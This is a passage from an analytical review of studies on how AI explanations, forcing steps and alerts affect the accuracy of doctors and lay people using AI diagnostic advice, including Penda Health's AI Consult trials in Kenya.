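| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

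These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. When the journal version, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026), came out in August, Xu told Columbia University that written explanations produced a gain of about 13 percent and a loss of about 21 percent, which matches the preprint.

The written reason increased acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points over the bare prediction and acceptance of wrong advice by 6.5 points, so it fails the test. It still gave the best average because people saw five times as much right advice as wrong. If the same rates held for other systems, the written reason would beat the bare prediction on average whenever the system was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the display that did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The differences in that column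 are also small enough to be due to chance.

The loss is larger than the gain partly because wrong advice had more chances to change a correct answer than right advice had to correct a wrong one. If people alone were right about 70 percent of the time on both sets of images, the AI contradicted them on 30 percent of the images it got right and 70 percent of those it got wrong. In those disagreements, right advice changed people's minds about 45 percent of the time with a written reason and 29 percent with the bare prediction. For wrong advice, the figures were 30 and 21 percent. By this count, written reasons helped, because they increased people's acceptance of right advice more than of wrong advice. But images that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and if people alone were right on only 30 percent of them, the two increases would be almost equal. The results therefore show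 that written reasons made all advice more persuasive, but leave it doubtful whether they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Other evidence suggests that lay people did not judge the reasoning. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with written reasons were about 12 points more accurate than those with heat maps and 9 points more accurate than those with similar cases. If they had weighed the argument, a poor one should have persuaded fewer of them. According to MIT, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

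The language model rarely described a sign that was absent from the photograph. More often, it cited a real warning sign of melanoma that the mole showed only partly or unclearly, which untrained readers would struggle to dispute. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the model sound more confident, so a more tentative explanation might have persuaded fewer people.

They suggest that similar cases may be safer for the public because they encourage active comparison, but their figures give little support to this. When the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17 points with similar cases, more than with heat maps or the bare prediction. Every comparison photograph matched the AI's prediction, so even a careful comparison showed people no examples of the alternative.

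### Primary care doctors naming rashes

The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task, since they had to name a skin condition rather than choose between two. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1 percent of the time. With the AI, these figures rose to 33 and 59.6 percent. The AI was right in about 79 percent of cases, so the doctors' first diagnoses would have been far more accurate if they had copied it every time. Many seem to have listed the AI's answer second or third.

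The bare prediction helped doctors most, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, and written reasons helped least, raising it by 17.7. MIT's account of the journal version reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. In the preprint, however, the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with written reasons doing anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better than the bare prediction. The data give no evidence that explanations helped doctors accept more of the right advice, though they don't show that explanations harmed doctors either.

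When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. But their accuracy started at only 11.5 percent, so even a doctor who adopted every wrong answer could fall by only about 11 points. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have been misled without any change in her score. The radiologists in the mammogram study started with much higher accuracy, and bad advice lowered it far more.

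A comparison with students gives better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice. Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. They suggest that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, while less experienced people may use those reasons to form an opinion.

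Xu and colleagues also classed people as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Because these people had been less accurate unaided, Xu and colleagues concluded that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition helps to produce the result. Anyone who answered wrongly every time the AI was wrong counts as deferential, including someone who would have got those cases wrong anyway. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 percent chance of being right on each such case would get two in a row wrong about 78 percent of the time.

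Written reasons did have one apparent benefit for doctors: the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without the AI. The improvement held when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made the match between confidence and accuracy worse in those cases. This could help patients, because a doctor who is rightly unsure can order a test or refer the patient. It is less useful if the correlation arose mainly because better doctors felt more confident, since each doctor would still not know which of her own answers to doubt. Xu and colleagues think wariness of language models made the doctors consider each case more carefully, but they did not test this.

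### Seeing the advice first

In the first round of decisions, the AI-first groups were more accurate than the human-first groups because only they had seen the advice. By the end of the second round, when everyone had seen it, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy for either lay people or doctors.

According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher in the AI-first group, but the difference was not significant. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in those who saw written reasons. Xu has emphasized this result as a sign that experts are vulnerable too. But the 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The measure also has the flaw described above.

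The direction of the result is still plausible, because someone who reads a fluent argument for pityriasis rosea before examining the photograph may notice the features that fit and overlook the others. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This may have a drawback, since clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial made better use of good advice when they saw it at the start.

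### Explanations and uncertain students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that the help and harm from explanations nearly balanced. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose 15 real cases each, giving probabilities before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4 percent of the time. The students were paid according to how accurate their probabilities were. Some saw a single diagnosis and others saw a set of probabilities, either with or without an explanation.

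Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the advice was wrong. They made the students more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that the students became more selective. Because the advice was right 73.4% of the time, the net gain should be about 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). Khanna and colleagues give 3.2, which matches the gains alone, before the losses are subtracted.

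They also estimated how accurate the students must have thought the AI was, given how much they changed their minds. With explanations, students behaved as if the AI were 88 percent accurate when it was right and 79 percent accurate when it was wrong. They gave right advice somewhat more weight, but they gave both kinds too much, since the AI was only 73 percent accurate. The difference doesn't show that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong, because students without explanations may also have found right advice more convincing.

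Explanations mainly affected students who had no clear favorite before they saw the advice. With an explanation, these students gained 13.8 points when the AI was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong, while confident students hardly changed. Students also underestimated how much an explanation would sway them by 23 percent. Warning people that explanations can be persuasive might therefore do little good, since they may not expect the warning to apply to them.

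Showing probabilities instead of a single diagnosis made the advice less persuasive, but adding an explanation made it more persuasive again. A designer who shows the system's uncertainty to make users careful could undo that effect by adding a fluent explanation.

### Radiologists and different kinds of explanation

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

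The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The list of five improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For the list, it counts only the AI's top choice.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
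|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted slightly more right advice than those who saw little explanation, and about the same amount of wrong advice. On these figures, the reasoning helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong, which is also what Spitzer and colleagues conclude.

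The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If radiologists had been checking the reasoning, flawed reasoning should have made them more doubtful, but they accepted a right diagnosis 94 percent of the time when the reasoning was flawed and 91 percent of the time when it was sound. They may have recognized the right diagnosis from the scan, or the longer text may have reminded them of relevant findings. Either could improve their accuracy even if they never checked the AI's reasoning.

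The AI's accuracy also differed by format. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, 15 when asked for a plain diagnosis, and 13 when asked for a list, counting only its top choice. The rates in the table therefore come from partly different cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the group with the list scored highest, at 96 percent against 94. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, so it doesn't disprove the effect. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same diagnosis and change only the reasoning.

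Designers who want to encourage second thoughts have reason to be careful with the list. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had pain and a mass in that eye, and tumors elsewhere. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye, because the long blindness suggested that the disease had started there. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors choose from it instead of considering other possibilities. Evaluative AI also begins by narrowing the options, so it could have the same weakness unless doctors can easily add their own.

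Radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference in their accuracy.

### Explanations and an unreliable system

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four formats for explaining an AI's diagnoses, using a more and a less reliable version of the same system. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with shadows on the lung that could be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. They studied each case for up to 90 seconds, then saw the AI's diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and chose one of three answers.

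The format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5 to 97.3 percent across formats. Accuracy was 97.5 percent with the reliable version and 95.5 percent with the unreliable one. The doctors made only about 30 mistakes in 880 decisions, too few to reveal a modest difference between formats. Because everyone saw an explanation, the experiment did not test whether an explanation was better than none.

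The formats did affect how long doctors took and how much they trusted the system. With decision trees, doctors took 79 seconds per case when the system was reliable and 107 when it was unreliable, compared with 85 and 91 seconds with tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying the advice. Trust, on a five-point scale, was 4.17 for highlighted text and 3.02 for tables, although doctors were right 96 to 97 percent of the time with both. Choosing the format doctors trusted most would therefore not have measurably improved their accuracy.

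### When the model is biased

All these experiments used errors that varied from case to case. A system can also be systematically wrong about one group of patients. An explanation might be especially valuable then, because it could show users that the model was relying on the wrong thing.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Some of the AI models they then saw were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray,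 and for the biased models they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Unbiased predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The heat-map explanations did no visible harm, but they did not protect clinicians from the bias, even though the evidence of it was on the screen.

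To address bias, Xu and colleagues instead trained their models to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. With the AI's help, the gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin fell from about 3 points to under 2. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which a system that was right only 47 percent of the time widened the gap among primary care doctors. Fixing the model beforehand is probably safer for patients than expecting a busy doctor to notice the bias from a heat map.

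### What makes an explanation worth checking

Explanations often fail to help people tell right advice from wrong because checking them takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, or because checking them reveals little. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough that people gain more from it than from guessing.

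One study used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants had to find the right exit, and a simulated AI suggested one, sometimes wrongly. An explanation could highlight the route so that participants could check whether it crossed a wall. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance, because people could solve the maze themselves and checking a marked route saved little work. In hard mazes, checking a marked route was much quicker than finding one, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations.

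On this account, ignoring an explanation can be sensible. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 cases, checking each explanation takes a minute, and a doctor thinks preventing an error is worth 30 minutes of her time. Checking all 100 cases takes 100 minutes. If the explanations expose eight of the ten errors, checking is worthwhile, because preventing eight errors is worth 240 minutes to her. If they expose only two, the benefit is worth 60 minutes, and she would do better to spend the time on something else. A design that forced her to read those explanations would increase her workload without catching many more errors.

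Checking an explanation helps people spot wrong advice only if the check tends to fail when the advice is wrong. The sentence about oval patches doesn't help in this way, because our doctor can confirm it in seconds without ruling out Lyme disease.

The difference can be large. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and its explanation is sound in 95 percent of the cases where it is right.

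| If the answer is wrong, the explanation still holds up | Chance the answer is right if the explanation holds up | Chance the answer is right if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time (mostly plausible) | 91% | 69% |
| 10% of the time (checkable) | 99% | 33% |

A doctor who carefully checks the merely plausible explanation and finds nothing wrong is only 1 point surer than she was before. Even if the check fails, she should usually accept the answer. A failed check of the checkable explanation, however, is a good reason to reject the answer. A language model that starts from the prediction will tend to produce merely plausible explanations, because it selects features that fit whether or not the prediction is right.

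A highlighted route through a maze is almost the ideal explanation, because anyone who sees that it crosses no walls knows the answer is right. Explanations of medical advice can seldom prove that the advice is right. The melanoma system that bases its diagnosis on listed characteristics comes closer than most, but a dermatologist who checks each one is checking only the steps the system took, and this check would miss a melanoma with none of those characteristics.

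Clinicians may not use explanations to check individual answers. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about alerts that predict when a patient will deteriorate. For one patient, two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. One method's main reason matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's reasons did. This did not greatly concern the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most when a tool was new or a case was unfamiliar, and less once they had learned from experience that the tool was useful.

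That is a reasonable attitude towards a tool with a good record, but it means the explanation does not help catch false alerts. All the alerts in the interviews were correct. A nurse on a ward would not know in advance whether an alert was correct, and two conflicting sets of reasons might be her only hint that it was wrong.

How hard an explanation is to check also depends on who is checking it. If the explanation is that one half of a mole does not match the other, a dermatologist can judge at a glance whether the difference is large enough to matter. A lay person can see that the halves differ slightly but doesn't know how much harmless moles vary. If the similar-cases display included photographs of harmless moles beside the melanomas, she could compare the two and might find reason to doubt the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues' display did not include such photographs, so we can infer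 little from its poor results about how that version would perform.

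## Whether prompts to question the system work in trials and in daily use

People rarely check an explanation when doing so takes effort. Cognitive forcing is meant to make them think anyway. To be useful, a forcing step has to prevent more harm from wrong advice than it causes by discouraging people from following correct advice. In a clinic, it also has to keep working after doctors have seen it hundreds of times.

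### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues knew of no earlier design built to reduce over-reliance on AI and shown to do so. They recruited 260 people online for the meal experiment and analyzed the answers of 199. Each person used two of the displays and answered 12 scored questions with each. On three of the 12, the simulated AI failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which people were supposed to replace, and wrongly suggested replacing one with few carbohydrates.

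The table compares people who had no AI, people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately (with or without a warning of low confidence), and people who had to answer, wait or click before seeing them.

| | No AI | Immediate display | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
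| All questions: right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 percent. But people without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the steps undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

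Forcing also didn't improve accuracy over all the questions. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the immediate display and 67 percent with a forcing step. The 19-point gain on the three questions the AI got wrong and the 5-point loss on the nine it got right nearly cancel out.

The three forcing steps (a 30-second wait, a button and a first answer) did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any one of them. People found the three steps as a group more complex than the immediate displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences were small enough to be due to chance.

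Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which they measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, high scorers made both choices correctly 2 percent of the time without a forcing step and 11 percent with one. For low scorers, the figures were 3 and 6 percent, a difference that could be chance. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and they worry that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The results for the easier task, choosing which ingredient to remove, give less cause for concern. Both groups became much better at it, with high scorers going from 8 to 29 percent correct and low scorers from 9 to 26 percent.

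The session took about 15 minutes and paid participants $2.50. The study shows that a forcing step can change how people respond to bad advice, but the participants were lay people who used each design for a dozen meals, so they had no time to get tired of it.

### Leaving part of the reasoning to the user

In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina ran three follow-up experiments on similar food choices. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better choices than people without help, but they learned nothing about nutrition. The same was true when they had to choose before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI gave only the explanation and left them to work out the answer, they both chose better and learned. Entering a diagnosis before reading the system's may therefore not prepare a doctor any better for the next patient, but having to work out the diagnosis from an explanation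 might.

In the experiments on partial explanations, people could add up the length of a path or reread a sentence to see whether they had finished the reasoning correctly. A doctor who reads "consider the number and shape of the patches" has no such check, and she could reach a wrong diagnosis just as confidently as a right one. Researchers would have to test partial explanations with clinicians to find out whether the benefits extend to medicine.

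### A warning light on each answer

The group in Pakistan that ran the trial of subtle errors in ChatGPT's advice later tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians trained in using AI to work through six written cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physician could open or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

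Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw two cues. The first stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second gave a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a traffic light.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85 percent, for example, an average rating of 80 percent would give a red light and an average of 95 percent would give an orange one.

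Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that a warning can protect doctors from a language model's errors, although the interval includes a very small benefit.

The published summary does not show whether the cues made physicians less willing to accept correct advice. The score averages all six cases, three with sound recommendations and three with flawed ones. If the cues made no difference on the sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But the same average could result from a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones. The cues would then lower the average score at a hospital whose system was wrong in one case in ten, because a gain of 20 points on a tenth of its cases adds 2 points to the average and a loss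 of 5 on the rest takes away 4.5. Separate results for the two kinds of case would show whether the cues lowered scores on the sound ones. The registry entry lists a comparison of cases with different lights among the trial's secondary aims.

The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show whether physicians needed the statement about general accuracy. The light can help only if it turns red on the right cases, which was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a clinic. Researchers had planted the errors in text that ChatGPT would otherwise have got right, so GPT-5.1 and the other two models were checking for errors they hadn't made. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own answers, and the other models may have picked up the same errors from similar training data. If our doctor submitted the photograph of the rash without mentioning the tick bite, all three models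 could agree on pityriasis rosea, and she would see a green light.

It is also unclear whether the physicians thought harder. They may have just treated a red light as a second opinion that the recommendation was wrong. That would still protect patients, but only to the extent that the light was accurate.

### Making doctors decide first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's. The trial by Everett and colleagues is the best test of this rule among practicing clinicians using a language model, and it offers only weak support. The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the human-first group 82 percent, but the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 points, so the order might matter more than this result suggests.

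Everett and colleagues compare both figures with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites and web searches. The 75 percent is the average for the human-first group's initial answers, before they saw the AI's analysis. No separate group used only conventional resources. The rise from 75 to 82 percent is therefore the difference between the same people's first and second answers to the same cases, and some of them might have improved on a second look without AI. The comparison between 75 and 85 percent involves different people, although random assignment should have made the groups similar.

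On these six cases, neither group did significantly better than the AI alone, which scored 87 percent in the results section and 90 percent in the abstract. Any contribution from the clinicians would be easier to see with an AI that made more mistakes.

The case for clinicians deciding before they consult the AI is weakest for the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group did better. Even there, the clinicians who decided first ended up 14.9 points above their own first answers. They may have done less well than the AI-first group because the model tended to repeat their diagnoses or because they were reluctant to give up an answer.

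*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations in which three recent models received either an expert's view of a case or a deliberately misleading one. The study measured, among other things, how often the models repeated the harmful next steps they had been given. As the title indicates, a clinician's input can improve or worsen a model's recommendations. Everett and colleagues found that telling their model to disregard the clinician's answer did not always work. It would be safer for the software to record the doctor's diagnosis but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

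That would not help with the doctor's own commitment to her answer. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, found that physicians who were confident in their first diagnosis looked for less information, judged it with more bias and changed their minds less often. Early suggestions had no clear and consistent effect on physicians' reasoning, even though previous studies had found that such suggestions made physicians more accurate. If confidence causes these problems, it might be better to ask doctors for two or three possible diagnoses than for one, since a list is easier to revise. Our doctor would then write "pityriasis rosea or Lyme disease" and read the system's answer with both in mind.

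Deciding first also takes time. Everett and colleagues' human-first group spent 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. That would add up to 46 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 30 patients. But these were hard cases with written answers, so a doctor who only had to type the name of a rash would lose much less time.

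A hospital that cares most about catching the system's mistakes might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy on other cases, but a trial without planted errors can't measure how many more mistakes the prompts would help its staff catch.

### Interruptions in Kenyan clinics

These trials lasted 15 to 75 minutes. Daily use also brings alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings tend to stop reading them. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, provide most of the care.

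Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' decisions, a reversal of the usual roles. Its warnings therefore prompt officers to question their own judgment rather than the system's. Its use can still show how clinicians respond when software interrupts them many times a day.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it came to interrupt people. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, much as in one of the designs in the meal experiment. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the model reads the record so far and returns one of three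 signals:

- A green tick means that it found no problem.
- A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or leave.
- A red alert marks a risk to safety. It appears as a pop-up that she has to read and acknowledge before she can continue, though she doesn't have to change anything.

Penda got several details wrong at first. The model showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that no busy clinic would fill, so Penda made it more lenient. Acknowledging one alert could trigger another check on a note the clinician was still writing, leaving her with one pop-up after another. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. An early design checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan and was embarrassed to take it back.

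From January to April 2025, Penda gave the alerts to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the model only recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues could therefore count how many visits began with a red signal and how many still had one at the end.

| | With alerts, at the start | With alerts, at the end | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of any part of the visit was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
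| Final check of any part was still red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% at the end |

At first the alerts made hardly any difference. Clinicians had to acknowledge each red pop-up, yet they left about as many problems in place as colleagues who never saw one, partly because the software had become slow and its alerts arrived too late. After Penda fixed that, respected colleagues coached the other clinicians every week, and each clinician was shown their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate of unresolved red alerts then fell by about half.

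Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, found the same pattern. In the first month, clinicians with alerts made 6 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without, a difference that could be due to chance. During the campaign they made 16 percent fewer, with errors in about 29 percent of visits rather than 35 percent. A mandatory pop-up can make clinicians click, but it apparently took managers and colleagues to get them to act on it. Even then, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped paying attention.

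These figures warrant caution because OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, and employs several of the co-authors. The reviewers also saw only the records, so a clinician could have improved her score or cleared a red alert by writing fuller notes, without changing the patient's care.

The colors were informative but far from reliable. When the last check on the diagnosis was red, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits, compared with 35 percent for yellow and 21 percent for green, so even a green tick did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30 percent whatever the color. However, the reviewers often disagreed with each other, which would make any real difference between colors harder to detect.

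### Better diagnoses without clear benefit to patients

A more independent trial followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI supplied computing credits to Penda but had no role in the design or analysis.

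Michigan Public (2026) describes one visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a possible sign of a heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," said Njeri, who credits the tool that double-checks her work.

Across 2,000 visits that an expert panel reviewed, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher. But patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Treatment counted as a failure if, among other things, patients came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or were harmed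 by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

The adjustment changes the direction of the result because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of those in the control group. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, the raw percentages are misleading.

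The trial was much too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the tool prevented 16 percent of diagnostic errors, as Korom and colleagues found, and every treatment failure resulted from such an error, failures would fall from 2 percent to only about 1.7 percent. Detecting that would take around 28,000 patients in each group, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Many failures have other causes, so the effect would be smaller still. Two weeks was also a short time to look for failures, so if Njeri had sent the infant home, the missed heart defect might not have counted as one.

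It may matter more that clinicians often did not follow the alerts' advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response clinically justified in only 284. So when the software interrupted these clinicians, their usual error was to disregard good advice. However, the panel worked from records, and the clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down.

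In this trial, nobody coached clinicians to act on the alerts or rewarded them for doing so, which may be why their response resembles the first month of the earlier study more than its later weeks. Agweyu and colleagues regard the lack of coaching and rewards as a strength because the trial shows what happens under ordinary conditions. A hospital could still see the two studies together as a reason to budget for coaching as well as software.

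The interruptions added little time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, though the overall distribution shifted slightly toward longer visits with it, and 95 percent of the patients surveyed thought their visit had been the right length. A check that runs in the background and interrupts only for serious problems takes much less time than a forcing step on every case. But AI Consult still interrupted often by most standards, since close to half of visits in the earlier study began with at least one red signal.

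### Whether the ability to question lasts

Prompts to question a system work only if the user can still judge the case without it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, citing a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors who had grown used to the software were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

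The study was observational, so it can show that unaided detection fell after the software arrived but not that the software caused the decline. The patients selected for examination without the software after it arrived may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have been busier in the later period. A comparison group of doctors who never had the software would show whether detection was falling anyway.

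A Norwegian study in 2026 found no clear change in unaided detection. That counts against the idea that doctors inevitably lose skill once they have used such software, but the study may also have been too small to detect a change. Researchers need about 820 unaided examinations from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and over 3,000 from each to detect a fall half as large. It therefore matters whether the Norwegian study's margin of error excludes a loss of six points. Even if it does, both findings could be right, because doctors may lose skill in clinics where they use the software for nearly every patient but keep their skill where they often work without the software.

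Stronger evidence that using the software worsens doctors' performance without it would come from randomly assigning them to work with or without it for some months, then testing both groups without it. This would compare doctors who had used the software with those who had not, rather than with their own earlier performance.

Results from the Kenyan clinics hint at the opposite effect. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 percent, so they were avoiding some problems before the software pointed them out. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool trained them. It might equally mean that they had learned what the software checked for in a record, such as a full set of vital signs, although recording those is good practice anyway. The clinicians also still had the tool, so the figure doesn't show how they would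 manage without it.

Penda could find out fairly easily, because its software can run without showing alerts. It could switch off the alerts for randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks, keep recording what the model would have flagged, and check whether their work stayed better than that of colleagues who had never used the tool. The same method would work for the forcing steps. A hospital could have some doctors diagnose every rash before seeing the system's answer and let others see the answer at once. It could then hide the answers from everyone for a month and compare how many cases of Lyme disease each group missed.

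## How much skepticism to ask for, and on which cases

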